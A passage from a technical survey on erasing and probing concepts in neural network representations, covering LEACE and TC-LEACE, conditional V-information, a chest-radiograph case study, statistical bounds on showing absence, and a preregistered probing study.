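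Samanta and colleagues also found a cause of the fading unrelated to hiding B. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution to the vector from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, but the length stayed at exactly 0.2 when they repeated the training with B always set to zero. B is independent of the other inputs, so it acts as noise for them in a crowded vector, and shrinking its contribution improves their reconstruction. The researchers used synthetic inputs and tiny networks, and they don't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

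### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can restore a concept, one response is to erase it again at every layer. *LEACE* calls this *concept scrubbing*. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, and runs the next layer on the edited vectors. It then fits a new eraser to that layer's output and continues this way through the last layer. Erasers that were all fitted on the unedited model could fail when applied together, because each edit changes the distribution of the vectors that later layers produce.

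Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. They placed the erasers at the input of each transformer block, just after normalisation, so normalisation couldn't undo the edit before the block processed it. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and measured the models' loss on another 4 million. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The unigram baseline in the table is the loss of a predictor that ignores context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. All figures are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

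| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

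Belrose and colleagues take the contrast with random directions as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The contrast is large, but the size of the loss can't measure how much the models rely on it. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 12B had a loss of 3.20, which is 0.54 above the unigram baseline of 2.66. The 160M and 6.9B models also ended above the baseline. A predictor with no information about context can reach the baseline, so missing information can't explain the excess. The later layers must be responding badly to vectors unlike any in their training.

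SAL and LEACE both guarantee linear guardedness wherever they are applied, yet on Pythia 12B the loss is 1.49 bits higher after SAL than after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL does more collateral damage, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. Some unknown share of LEACE's effect may also be collateral damage. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions may carry little that the model needs, whereas the directions that separate nouns from verbs may also carry much other information.

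*Hidden, Not Deleted* gives a simple case of such sharing. If the directions of features A and B have cosine ρ, a linear map that preserves A and removes B must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 7 when ρ is 0.99. When the two directions lie on one line, no such map exists, and LEACE roughly doubled the error on A when it removed B from the small networks.

Scrubbing also leaves nonlinear traces of the concept, and a block can make the concept linearly readable again before the next erasure. Belrose and colleagues suggest scrubbing during training, but note that a network might then learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly. They also call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

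### Does the network use the concept?

Researchers often erase a concept to find out whether a network uses it. This is the test that Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and that Belrose and colleagues repeated on BERT. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues set out the test in four steps. A researcher checks that

1. the model contains the information;
2. it performs worse after the information is removed;
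3. the drop is larger than after removing the same amount of random information;
4. putting the information back restores most of the performance.

The fourth step is needed because the first three can wrongly suggest that a classifier used gender. Suppose X is a single number, +1 or −1, that records whether a biography mentions sport, and it agrees with the author's gender 60 per cent of the time. A classifier uses only this number to pick out sports journalists. To erase gender linearly, LEACE has to set every X to 0, so the classifier fails, and steps 1 and 2 suggest that it used gender. Step 3 can't help, because a one-dimensional vector has no other direction to remove. In step 4, adding gender back would restore the mention of sport only 60 per cent of the time, so performance would stay poor.

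According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, amnesic probing assumes that the property is decodable and that an eraser can remove it cleanly. If the first assumption fails, the test can miss a concept the network depends on. For example, a network that computes x₁x₂ from the four points and outputs the result depends entirely on Z, because its output is Z. But the class means are already equal, so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged and the test finds no effect.

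A null result can also come from redundancy. One attention head in AION-1's first block encoded spatial extent better than any other, with a probe R² of 0.767, yet zeroing its output changed the R² of the redshift prediction by less than 0.002 at every level of spatial extent. The other eleven heads together still supported a probe R² of 0.771, so removing one head left the information available. We know the model uses spatial extent because the R² of the prediction fell from 0.931 to 0.556 when Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness.

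Another head in that block showed the opposite pattern. Zeroing it lowered the R² of the redshift prediction by 0.108 for the dustiest fifth of galaxies, but linear probes found little about dust in its output (an R² of 0.264). When Zhang and colleagues erased that linear information, the prediction suffered no more than under a shuffled-label control. They conclude that the prediction doesn't rely on the dust information that probes find there. This is well supported only for linear information, because a small neural probe had reached an R² of 0.397 on the same output, and a linear eraser might not remove what that probe used.

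A network can use a concept that no decoder can recover from its representation, if "use" means that changing the concept in an individual input changes the output. Let the concept Z and another variable T be independent fair coins, and suppose the network's vector records only whether they match. The vector is independent of Z, so no decoder can predict Z from it better than chance. Yet flipping Z while T stays the same always changes the vector, and with it the output of a network that reports whether the coins match. *LEACE* states that a model can use a concept only if its outputs share significant mutual information with it, which is not true under this definition of use.

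Activation patching can detect this kind of use. A researcher runs the network on two inputs with the same T and opposite values of Z, replaces the vector in one run with the vector from the other, and sees the output flip. This works because, among inputs with the same T, the vector determines Z completely.

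## Absence within groups and on other data

V-information averages a decoder's log loss over inputs, and the equal-means condition averages vectors over inputs. *LEACE* accordingly defines guardedness for X and Z with a given joint distribution. A concept can therefore be absent from a vector over all inputs but present within a group of them, or the reverse.

### Two small cases

Let Y be a second property of the input, and let Y and Z each be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

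Suppose first that Y and Z are independent and X = YZ, so X records only whether they match. As with the two coins in the previous section, X alone contains no information about Z, but X and Y together determine it.

Suppose that X = Y, and that Y agrees with Z 90 per cent of the time. X then carries 0.53 bits of information about Z. But among inputs with the same Y, X is constant, so it adds no information about Z for someone who already knows Y.

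Z is *conditionally absent* given Y if, among inputs that share a value of Y, no decoder in V beats the trivial loss for that group. If V contains every function, this means that the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y) is zero. That quantity appears in the chain rule:

I(X, Y; Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y).

The first term on the right is what Y reveals by itself, which no edit to X can change, and the second is what X adds.

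| Bits about Z | From X alone | From Y alone | Added by X once Y is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = YZ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X = Y | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

Plain absence concerns a reader who has only the vector. If the reader already has Y or is entitled to learn it, conditional absence is the relevant test, because it asks whether the vector reveals anything about the concept beyond what Y reveals.

### Conditional V-information

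Hewitt and colleagues extended V-information to this second question:

I_V(X → Z | Y) = H_V(Z | Y) − H_V(Z | X, Y).

Every decoder in V now takes both X and Y. Replacing X with a constant, such as the zero vector, hides it from the decoder. V must satisfy a broader form of optional ignorance, which requires that for any decoder in V and any fixed value of the hidden input, V also contains a decoder that always behaves as if the input had that value. This keeps the quantity from going negative. Researchers estimate it by training one probe on Y with zeros in place of X and another on both X and Y, then subtracting the second probe's loss from the first's.

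Hewitt and colleagues wanted a fairer way to compare a layer with a baseline. The usual method subtracts the loss of a probe on the layer from the loss of a probe on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the word itself, and the layer records part of speech only for words whose tag depends on context. A probe on the layer predicts tags worse than a probe on the word, so the difference is negative, even though the layer contains information that the word lacks.

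Y was ELMo's context-free word vectors. Measured by subtraction, information about part of speech dropped from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second, but with conditioning it dropped only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a later language model, most of the part-of-speech information that seemed to fade in the deeper layers was already available from the word vectors. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

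An extra input can't raise the best achievable loss, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one. For sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer, the conditional estimate was 0.17 and the subtracted estimate was 0.18, so they must contain some training or sampling error.

The result also depends on how decoders combine X with Y. Hewitt and colleagues' log-linear decoders take the concatenation of X and Y as input. When X = YZ, this input gives the four-point example again, so the conditional V-information is 0. But a separate linear decoder for each value of Y recovers the full bit. A claim of conditional absence should therefore state whether the decoder may differ between groups.

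*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional V-information as what is usable beyond a known variable, so it can also be positive when a representation adds no information to that variable. For example, let Y be the pair of signs from the four points, Z their product, and X a copy of Z. X adds nothing to what Y determines, but log-linear decoders gain 1 bit from X because they can't compute the product from Y. This problem goes away if Y has few values and V can fit the frequency of Z for each one.

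### Why an eraser has to choose

Let Y and Z be yes-or-no properties, and write β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) for the strength of their association. Suppose Z is conditionally absent for linear decoders, so that X has the same mean for both values of Z within each group. Call these means m₁ for Y = 1 and m₀ for Y = 0. Each class mean of Z is then a mixture of m₁ and m₀, and

μ₁ − μ₀ = β(m₁ − m₀).

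If β isn't zero, the class means of Z can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case linear decoders can't read Y either. He and colleagues conclude that no edit can guard Z linearly both overall and within groups while preserving a linear signal about Y. The same argument works for the average of any function of X, so requiring full independence leads to the same conflict.

LEACE guards Z over the whole distribution, but not necessarily within groups. If Y and Z agree 90 per cent of the time, LEACE maps the vector (Y, Z) to (Y − 0.8Z, 0). When Z is +1, the first coordinate is 0.2 for 90 per cent of inputs and −1.8 for the rest, and when Z is −1 the signs are reversed. These are the values from the earlier one-dimensional example divided by five, so ordinary erasure can produce that unusual distribution. Both class means are 0, but among inputs where Y is +1, the coordinate is 0.2 when Z is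 +1 and 1.8 when Z is −1, so a linear decoder for that group recovers Z perfectly.

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the class means within each group instead. It runs LEACE against two targets, one per group. Each target equals Z minus the group's mean of Z inside the group and 0 outside it. The result is a single affine map that removes at most two directions and needs no labels when applied to new vectors. It maps (Y, Z) to (Y, 0.8Y), which reveals Z only through Y.

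LEACE can leave Z readable within groups even when Y and Z aren't associated. For example, when X = YZ, the class means are already equal, so LEACE leaves X unchanged.

### Chest tubes and diagnoses

He and colleagues tested this on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Y was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and Z was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a pneumothorax, against 11 per cent of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts tube status with an AUROC of 0.886.

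They computed vectors with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, and fitted the erasers and the attackers on different patients. Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. For the within-diagnosis figures below, the attacker also received the true diagnosis, and the score compares only images with the same diagnosis.

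| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE vectors pass two common checks. A linear probe on the fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees, and the attack from the vector alone stays below 0.886. No attack could exceed 0.886 if the vectors gave no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, so a higher score would prove conditional leakage. A lower score doesn't rule it out, and here the attacker could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

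LEACE also made treated cases harder to find. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for distinguishing images with both a pneumothorax and a tube from images with neither. For images with a pneumothorax but no tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The example (Y − 0.8Z, 0) has the same pattern, since inputs with both properties have a first coordinate of 0.2, near the threshold, and those with only Y have a first coordinate of 1.8.

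TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis without making tubes noticeably easier to detect within a diagnosis. Like LEACE's, its guarantee covers only linear decoders, and it did not stop the neural attacker. Part of the signal that logistic regression found came from fitting the erasers on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted them on the released vectors themselves, logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The theorem explains the small difference that remains.

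A third eraser raised the neural attacker's within-diagnosis AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. It regresses the vectors on the tube label and subtracts the fitted part, much as Oracle LEACE does. AUROC rose because the subtracted difference partly reflects diagnosis, and the patients being compared all have the same diagnosis.

The hospital evidence covers only one pair of properties, and each test fold had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He et al. therefore also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with four vision models. After LEACE, the average within-group AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900. Attackers without Y scored about as well, so this mostly shows that neural networks can recover information that a linear eraser leaves. The effect was smaller for linear attackers. With CLIP's vectors, a logistic regression given Y reached 0.579 on average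 and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of pairs. Over all 85 pairs, TC-LEACE's advantage in preserving the task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Separate probes for each class

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports a similar test, with a separate linear probe for each class of the task. Each test input goes to the probe for its true class. The score is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect prediction, with both values of the concept weighted equally. The last column below shows results with an added small neural network, trained to disentangle the task from the concept before LEACE erases the concept.

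| Task | Concept | Unedited | LEACE | Disentangled, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or waterbird | Background of the photograph | 86 | 72 | 61 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Dialect | 62 | 38 | 30 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of gender or orientation | 52 | 33 | 10 |

On the same scale, a single linear probe that ignored the task had scored within the required limit of 10 on all the edited vectors. The score for the biographies pools both professions, and profession predicts gender in the test data, so guessing gender from profession alone would score 76. The score of 95 after LEACE is well above that, so the vectors must reveal gender within professions. In the other three test sets, task and concept are independent, so guessing from the task label alone would score 0.

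Disentangling lowered the within-class score on three of the four datasets, but a nonlinear probe that ignored the task did slightly better afterwards on all four. The lower scores therefore don't show that the concept had been removed.

### When the population changes

Equal class means on one dataset can become unequal on another, even if the network, the eraser and every individual vector stay the same. For example, the LEACE edit Y − 0.8Z equalises the class means on the data it was fitted to, where Y and Z agree 90 per cent of the time. On data where Y and Z are independent, the same edit gives class means of −0.8 and 0.8, and a log-linear decoder gains 0.34 bits.

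Full independence can fail in the same way. When X = YZ and Y is +1 half the time, X is independent of Z. If Y is instead +1 for 90 per cent of inputs, X equals Z 90 per cent of the time and carries 0.53 bits of information about Z.

Conditional absence is more robust when only the mix of Y and Z changes. If X has the same distribution for both values of Z within each group, making some combinations of Y and Z more common doesn't alter those distributions. The edit (Y, 0.8Y) carries no information about Z beyond what Y carries, however strongly Y and Z are associated. But a new hospital with different scanners could change the distributions within each group.

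*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) considers concept probes trained on one dataset and used on another. Its analysis assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that inputs occur with different frequencies in the two datasets but a given input is equally likely to have the concept in both. The same decision rule on the inputs is then best for both. A claim of absence can still fail to transfer. The assumption holds for the four points, but making (1, 1) more common raised the log-linear V-information from 0 to 0.17 bits.

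Checking whether a concept is absent from a new population requires fitting new decoders on that population. In the bird, tweet and comment datasets, the task and concept labels agree for 90 to 95 per cent of training examples but only half of test examples. The overall leakage probe was fitted on the training vectors, where LEACE makes the best linear probe a constant. Such a probe stays near chance on the test vectors too, whether or not their class means differ.

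Measuring V-information within a subgroup requires fitting a decoder on that subgroup. *Pointwise V-information* is the log of the probability a decoder gives the true value with X, minus the same log without X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that its average over a subgroup isn't the subgroup's V-information, because the decoder was trained on a different distribution. For example, when X = Y − 0.8Z, the best log-linear decoder of Z on the original fitting data ignores X, so every input's pointwise V-information is 0. A decoder fitted only where Y = +1 gains 0.47 bits from X, which is all the uncertainty about Z in that subgroup.

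### What the labels stand for

A claim of absence is about the recorded labels for Z, which may contain mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm to erasure. If a balanced yes-or-no label is wrong for a fraction η of inputs, regardless of the vector, the difference in class means shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η but keeps its direction. With enough data, an eraser fitted to the noisy labels therefore still removes the right direction. However, the mistakes weaken a test for absence, because V-information falls roughly with the square of the difference in means. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, 0.02 bits of V-information measure as about 0.007, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

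Systematic labeling mistakes are worse. If annotators record chest tubes only in patients with a pneumothorax, equal mean representations with and without the recorded label don't imply equal means with and without tubes. Many public radiograph datasets take their labels from written reports, but experts marked the tubes in the CANDID-PTX images, which is partly why He et al. chose that dataset.

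A yes-or-no label can also hide differences in how strongly a concept is present. In the dataset of online comments, *Operational Abstractions* counts the concept as present if any of eight identity attributes has a rating above zero. Suppose X is 0 for comments that don't mention identity, and −1, 0 and 1 for comments with slight, moderate and strong mentions respectively, with all three kinds of mention equally common. Both class means are 0, so the yes-or-no concept is absent for linear decoders, although X perfectly separates slight mentions from strong ones. Using four labels instead of two would reveal this difference.

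Other labels are proxies. The biographies' gender labels come from pronouns, and the tweet benchmark uses dialect as a proxy for the author's race. Erasing even a good proxy can leave the concept fully decodable. Suppose the concept Z and its proxy Y each take the values ±1 and agree 90 per cent of the time, and LEACE erases Y from the vector (Y, Z). What remains is Z − 0.8Y, which always has the same sign as Z, so a linear decoder can still read Z perfectly.

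A claim of absence should therefore state which inputs it covers, how they were labelled, which variables it holds fixed, and how strongly the concept is associated with other properties that can be decoded from the vector. For TC-LEACE, an exact claim would be that no linear decoder predicts expert-marked chest tubes better than a constant does, under any convex loss, among images with the same diagnosis in the Dunedin radiographs used to fit the method.

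## Showing absence from a finite sample

To show that a concept is present relative to a class V, a researcher needs only one decoder that beats the trivial loss on new inputs. Since the best decoder in V is at least as good as a trained decoder f,

I_V(X → Z) ≥ H_V(Z) − expected loss of f,

and held-out examples give an estimate of the right side. Absence requires an upper bound on I_V, so it is a claim about every decoder in V, including those that nobody trained.

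Testing one decoder can't bound the accuracy of every decoder in the class. Suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no concept is right on exactly half of n new inputs. The standard error of its accuracy is 0.5/√n, so about 1,100 inputs are enough to say with 95 per cent confidence that this probe's accuracy is below 52.5 per cent. Another decoder in the class might still reach 90 per cent, and testing the first probe on more inputs wouldn't reveal it.

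### How a decoder misses a readable concept

A probe may have too few training examples. *Before the Choice*, a study of whether a language model represents the options it rejects, uses a probe to identify which of twelve candidate states the model's chosen action leads to. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.62 to 0.75 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 to 852 examples.

The layer matters too. The same probe scored 0.40 at layer 56 and 0.75 at layer 40. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for demographic information that only some of the texts contained. The best layer was never the last, and its AUROC was 0.9 to 6 percentage points higher than the last layer's. A probe can also miss a concept by reading the wrong token, such as one that comes before the relevant words in a left-to-right model.

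Heavy regularisation can keep a probe's weights so close to zero that the probe barely uses the vector. Poor optimisation can leave a neural probe at chance accuracy when a support vector machine succeeds, as Akbari and colleagues found.

A richer class of decoders doesn't necessarily detect a concept more often. With 300 texts, Hai and Li's linear probes detected the concept in 69 of 72 settings, small neural networks in 53, and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel in 46. The networks can closely approximate any linear decoder, but there were too few examples for training to find a good one.

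### A bound over the whole class

Xu and colleagues prove a bound that covers every decoder in V at once. Let Î_V be the V-information computed on a sample of N examples, using the lowest average losses that decoders in V can reach on that sample. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the class V. To compute it, we assign each example a random sign, find the decoder in V whose log-probabilities correlate most strongly with the signs, and average that correlation over many draws. A rich class can match random signs well, so showing absence relative to it takes more data. R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

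For one class they work out the bound explicitly. Z is a number or vector of length at most k_y, X has length at most k_x, and each decoder outputs a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean is Wx + b, where (W, b) has norm at most 1. With M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π, the bound becomes

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ M/√(4N) · (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))).

If both lengths are at most 1, M is 5.84. For 90 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bracket is 10.8. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 5.84/200 × 10.8, or about 0.31 nats. V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats in this setting, so a sample value of zero can't rule out a true value of more than half the maximum. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, so reducing it to 0.01 nats takes about 10 million examples.

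The constants are rough. Adding the terms as the proof derives them gives 0.26 to 0.40 nats for 10,000 examples, depending on how tightly one bounds B, but the order of magnitude is the same.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the length of X. A vector of 4,096 features with variance 1 has a length of about 64, and setting k_x to 64 raises the margin to 228 nats, which is too large to be useful. Dividing every vector by 64 restores the smaller margin, but the cap on the weights then makes the decoders weak. If Z is the sign of one feature, and that feature is now ±1/64, the V-information is only 0.016 nats, even though a linear threshold would recover Z perfectly.

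The bound also requires bounded log-probabilities, which excludes log-linear decoders with unrestricted weights. It further requires the true minimum loss on the sample. Convex training can find that minimum, but training a neural probe may stop well above it, in which case the probe's result plus the margin isn't a valid upper limit.

### Noise in the class means

For linear decoders, the equal-means theorem offers a more direct route, which is to estimate the class means and see whether they differ. They always will in a finite sample. If X has d uncorrelated features with variance 1 and tells us nothing about Z, and n examples divide equally between two classes, each coordinate of the difference in means has variance 4/n. The typical length of the difference is then

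√(4d/n).

Suppose a binary label is unrelated to the representation X, and a sample of 10,000 examples is split evenly between the two classes. With 4,096 features, the distance between the class means in the sample, measured relative to the spread of X, is about 1.28, although the true difference is zero. Correlations between the features don't change this figure. Least-squares regression fitted to the same noise explains about 41 per cent of the variance of the label on the fitting data and none on new data.

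Hai and Li encountered this problem in a simulation with 768 features, 300 examples and a true separation of zero. The usual estimate of the separation was 3.24, close to the 3.2 that the formula gives. They reduced the estimate to 0.50 by cross-fitting. This means estimating the difference in means separately on two halves of the data and multiplying the two estimates together, so that their independent errors tend to cancel.

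One can also subtract the expected noise, 4d/n, from the squared distance. If the features are normally distributed and their covariance is known, the standard error of the corrected estimate is (4/n)√(2d), or 0.036 for 4,096 features and 10,000 examples. An estimate of exactly zero then has an upper 95 per cent limit of about 0.011 bits, using the earlier approximation of 0.18 bits per unit of squared distance. This limit is far tighter than the general bound because it relies on much stronger assumptions. In practice the researcher must also estimate the covariance, which adds error.

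### Why an exact eraser is approximate on new data

LEACE and mean projection equalise the class means of the sample used to fit them. The true class means differ slightly from the sample means, so some of the difference between the true means remains.

Suppose the true means are 2 standard deviations apart, again with 4,096 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 within a class. A researcher fits mean projection to 10,000 balanced examples. The difference between the sample means is the true difference, of length 2, plus noise of length 1.28 at nearly a right angle to it. The deleted direction is about 33 degrees from the true one, which leaves a difference of 2 × sin 33°, or about 1.08 standard deviations. The best linear decoder's AUROC on new inputs falls from 0.92 to 0.78, still above the chance level of 0.5. With a million fitting examples, the remaining difference would be only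 0.13 standard deviations.

This is one reason logistic regression could still find chest tubes when He and colleagues fitted their erasers on other patients. Nonlinear erasers have the same problem, so Simai and colleagues check theirs with dependence tests and neural probes on held-out data.

### A procedure for a credible null

The following steps make a failure to decode more informative:

1. Fix a tolerance ε before looking at the results, along with the layer, the token position and the loss, or a rule for choosing them on separate data.
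2. Train decoders from several families, with enough tuning to give each a fair chance.
3. Plant a signal of size ε in the vectors and check that the same procedure finds it.
4. Test on groups that training didn't include, such as new patients or new sentence templates, and base the error bars on the number of groups if inputs within a group are alike.
5. Claim absence only if an upper confidence limit on the decodable information lies below ε.

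The last step is an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that there is no effect, and a small, noisy sample usually gives too little evidence to reject it. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the effect is at least ε, so the researcher can claim absence only after collecting enough data to reject that hypothesis.

Researchers can work out in advance how much data they need. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses power analysis to judge whether a dataset is large enough to compare two probes, and treats a power of at least 0.8 as the usual standard. In the accuracy example above, 1,100 test inputs are enough only if the probe scores 50 per cent or below on them. A probe whose true accuracy is 50 per cent needs about 2,500 inputs to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. The resulting limit still applies only to the trained probe,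 so the procedure also needs a planted signal.

A researcher can plant a known signal by giving each input a random label and shifting its vector slightly in a fixed direction, with the sign of the shift set by the label. For a signal of 0.01 bits (class means 0.24 standard deviations apart) in 4,096 dimensions, the best linear decoder is right 54.7 per cent of the time. But a probe that takes its direction from the class means of 10,000 examples mostly follows noise and is right only 50.9 per cent of the time. If a probe for a real concept scores 50 per cent under these conditions, that is little evidence that the concept is absent, because the probe would score almost the same with a signal of this size present.

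A naturally occurring concept that the vectors are known to contain can also serve as a positive control, though it may be much easier to decode than the concept under test. Hewitt and Liang's control task checks a probe's capacity in a similar way.

### When a bias probe can detect anything

Hai and Li turn this reasoning into a formula for linear probes that look for demographic information in language models. In their model, a fraction α of the texts contain a marker, such as "man" or "woman", and the rest are neutral. Vectors from marked texts form two normally distributed clusters, one for each group, whose centres are s standard deviations apart. Neutral vectors lie around the midpoint, and their labels are random. The highest possible AUROC is then

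α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms correspond to pairs of texts, one from each group, in which both, one or neither is marked.

On n held-out texts, divided equally between the groups, a score unrelated to the label has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3n). A test can detect the signal reliably only if the highest possible AUROC exceeds 0.5 by a sufficient multiple of this error. For weak signals, that requires α to be at least

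α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂)/(s√n).

Here z₁ is 1.64 for a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. With 300 texts and clusters one standard deviation apart, about 29 per cent of the texts must be marked. For very large separations the weak-signal formula no longer applies, and the requirement levels off at about 9 per cent. If fewer texts are marked than required, Hai and Li recommend reporting the study as "underpowered" instead of calling the model unbiased.

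α* applies only to tests based on AUROC, so they overstate its scope when they describe it as a limit on any audit. Suppose only 6 of the 300 texts are marked, the clusters are far apart and the right direction is known. The six marked texts then have extreme scores, all on the side that matches their labels. That would happen by chance only once in 64 times, so a test that uses only extreme scores can detect a signal well below the AUROC threshold.

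The threshold is too low for trained probes, because they also have to learn the direction. On synthetic data, they reached 50 per cent power only when α was about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical value. Since the required n grows with 1/α², finding a given signal takes roughly four to six times as many texts as the formula gives.

The formula for the highest AUROC matched synthetic data to within 0.006. Hai and Li then tested it on six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). For each of the 24 combinations, they measured s once on fully marked texts and predicted the AUROC at nine values of α. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. But the measured separations were between 8 and 40, where the predicted AUROC hardly depends on s. They also assigned random labels to the neutral texts, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic of diluting clear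 examples with uninformative ones.

They also ran the whole procedure on pure noise. Each probe was cross-validated with five random seeds, and treating the five results as independent gave false positives in 22 to 37 per cent of runs instead of 5 per cent. Cross-validation itself widened the spread of AUROC under the null, because probes from different folds share training labels. Multiplying the theoretical standard error by 1.4 brought false positives below 5 per cent in every valid setting, but it nearly doubles the number of texts needed for a given power.

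### A preregistered null and its diagnosis

For *Before the Choice*, Sion Israel Sion gave the language model Gemma-4-31B small mazes described by written rules. The model had to choose between two actions, each leading to a different branch. From the vector just before the answer, a probe predicted which of six candidate states lay midway along the branch the model did not choose. The probe counted as successful only if it was right on both mazes in a related pair, which would happen by chance about 2.8 per cent of the time.

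Sion fixed the probe, the comparisons and the criterion in advance, then opened the sealed test set once. On 293 pairs of mazes, the probe was right 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no internal vectors. The probe had to outperform four baselines but outperformed only one.

Sion then examined whether the vectors lacked the information or the probe couldn't read it. The same type of probe also failed to identify states printed in the prompt, which a text-based control recovered easily. Simple linear decoders could read other properties from the vectors, such as the model's choice, with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. The probe failed because it represented the candidates using the embeddings of their arbitrary labels outside any context. The preregistered result was therefore a measurement failure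 and gave little evidence about the model.

Replacing those embeddings with vectors from the places where the model reads each label raised paired accuracy to about 69 per cent. But the maze had only two states at that depth, so a decoder that identified the chosen one could get the other by elimination. A control that did so scored 82 per cent, so the improvement didn't show that the vectors held separate information about the rejected branch.

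Sion therefore built pairs of mazes in which the chosen branch and the candidates' vectors were identical, but a different state on the rejected branch led to the reward. In the first run, the probe identified that state 47.9 per cent of the time, with chance at 50. It also failed a positive control, identifying a state on the chosen branch 39.9 per cent of the time against a required 80, so Sion classed the result as inconclusive. With more data and a layer selected by the positive control, the probe passed the control at 88.6 per cent. Its accuracy on the rejected branch was then 52.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 48.0 to 55.7).

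This null is much better supported than the first, but it wouldn't pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, because the interval extends above 55 per cent. A confirmatory test with 600 new families of mazes would have had only about 0.35 power to detect a 2-point advantage, so Sion didn't run it. The result also depended on the order of the rules. Accuracy rose to 70.3 per cent when the rules that differed came before the places where the model read the candidates.

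A simulation uncovered an error in the original test for these pairs. The test assumed that guessing would get both mazes right a quarter of the time. But the correct answer switches within each pair, so a probe that always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time by chance. In simulations, such a probe passed the test every time. Sion replaced the test before collecting the data.

### Certificates for every decoder

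Research on fair representations has produced upper limits that hold for every decoder, but only for restricted representations. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) consider a data producer who releases vectors to others and wants to guarantee that no classifier trained on them will treat two groups very differently. They require the guarantee to hold with high probability for the actual finite sample, without assumptions about the data distribution or the classifier. It must also be computable on real data and give a limit below 1, the largest possible difference.

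For any yes-or-no classifier, the difference between the groups' rates of "yes" is at most the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions of vectors. Estimating TV for a neural encoder is intractable in general. If nearly every input has its own vector, a researcher rarely sees the same vector twice and can't estimate how often each group produces it. FARE instead uses a decision tree that maps every input to one of k cells and gives all inputs in a cell the same vector. A decoder can then only choose an answer for each cell, and the researcher can count the inputs from each group in each cell.

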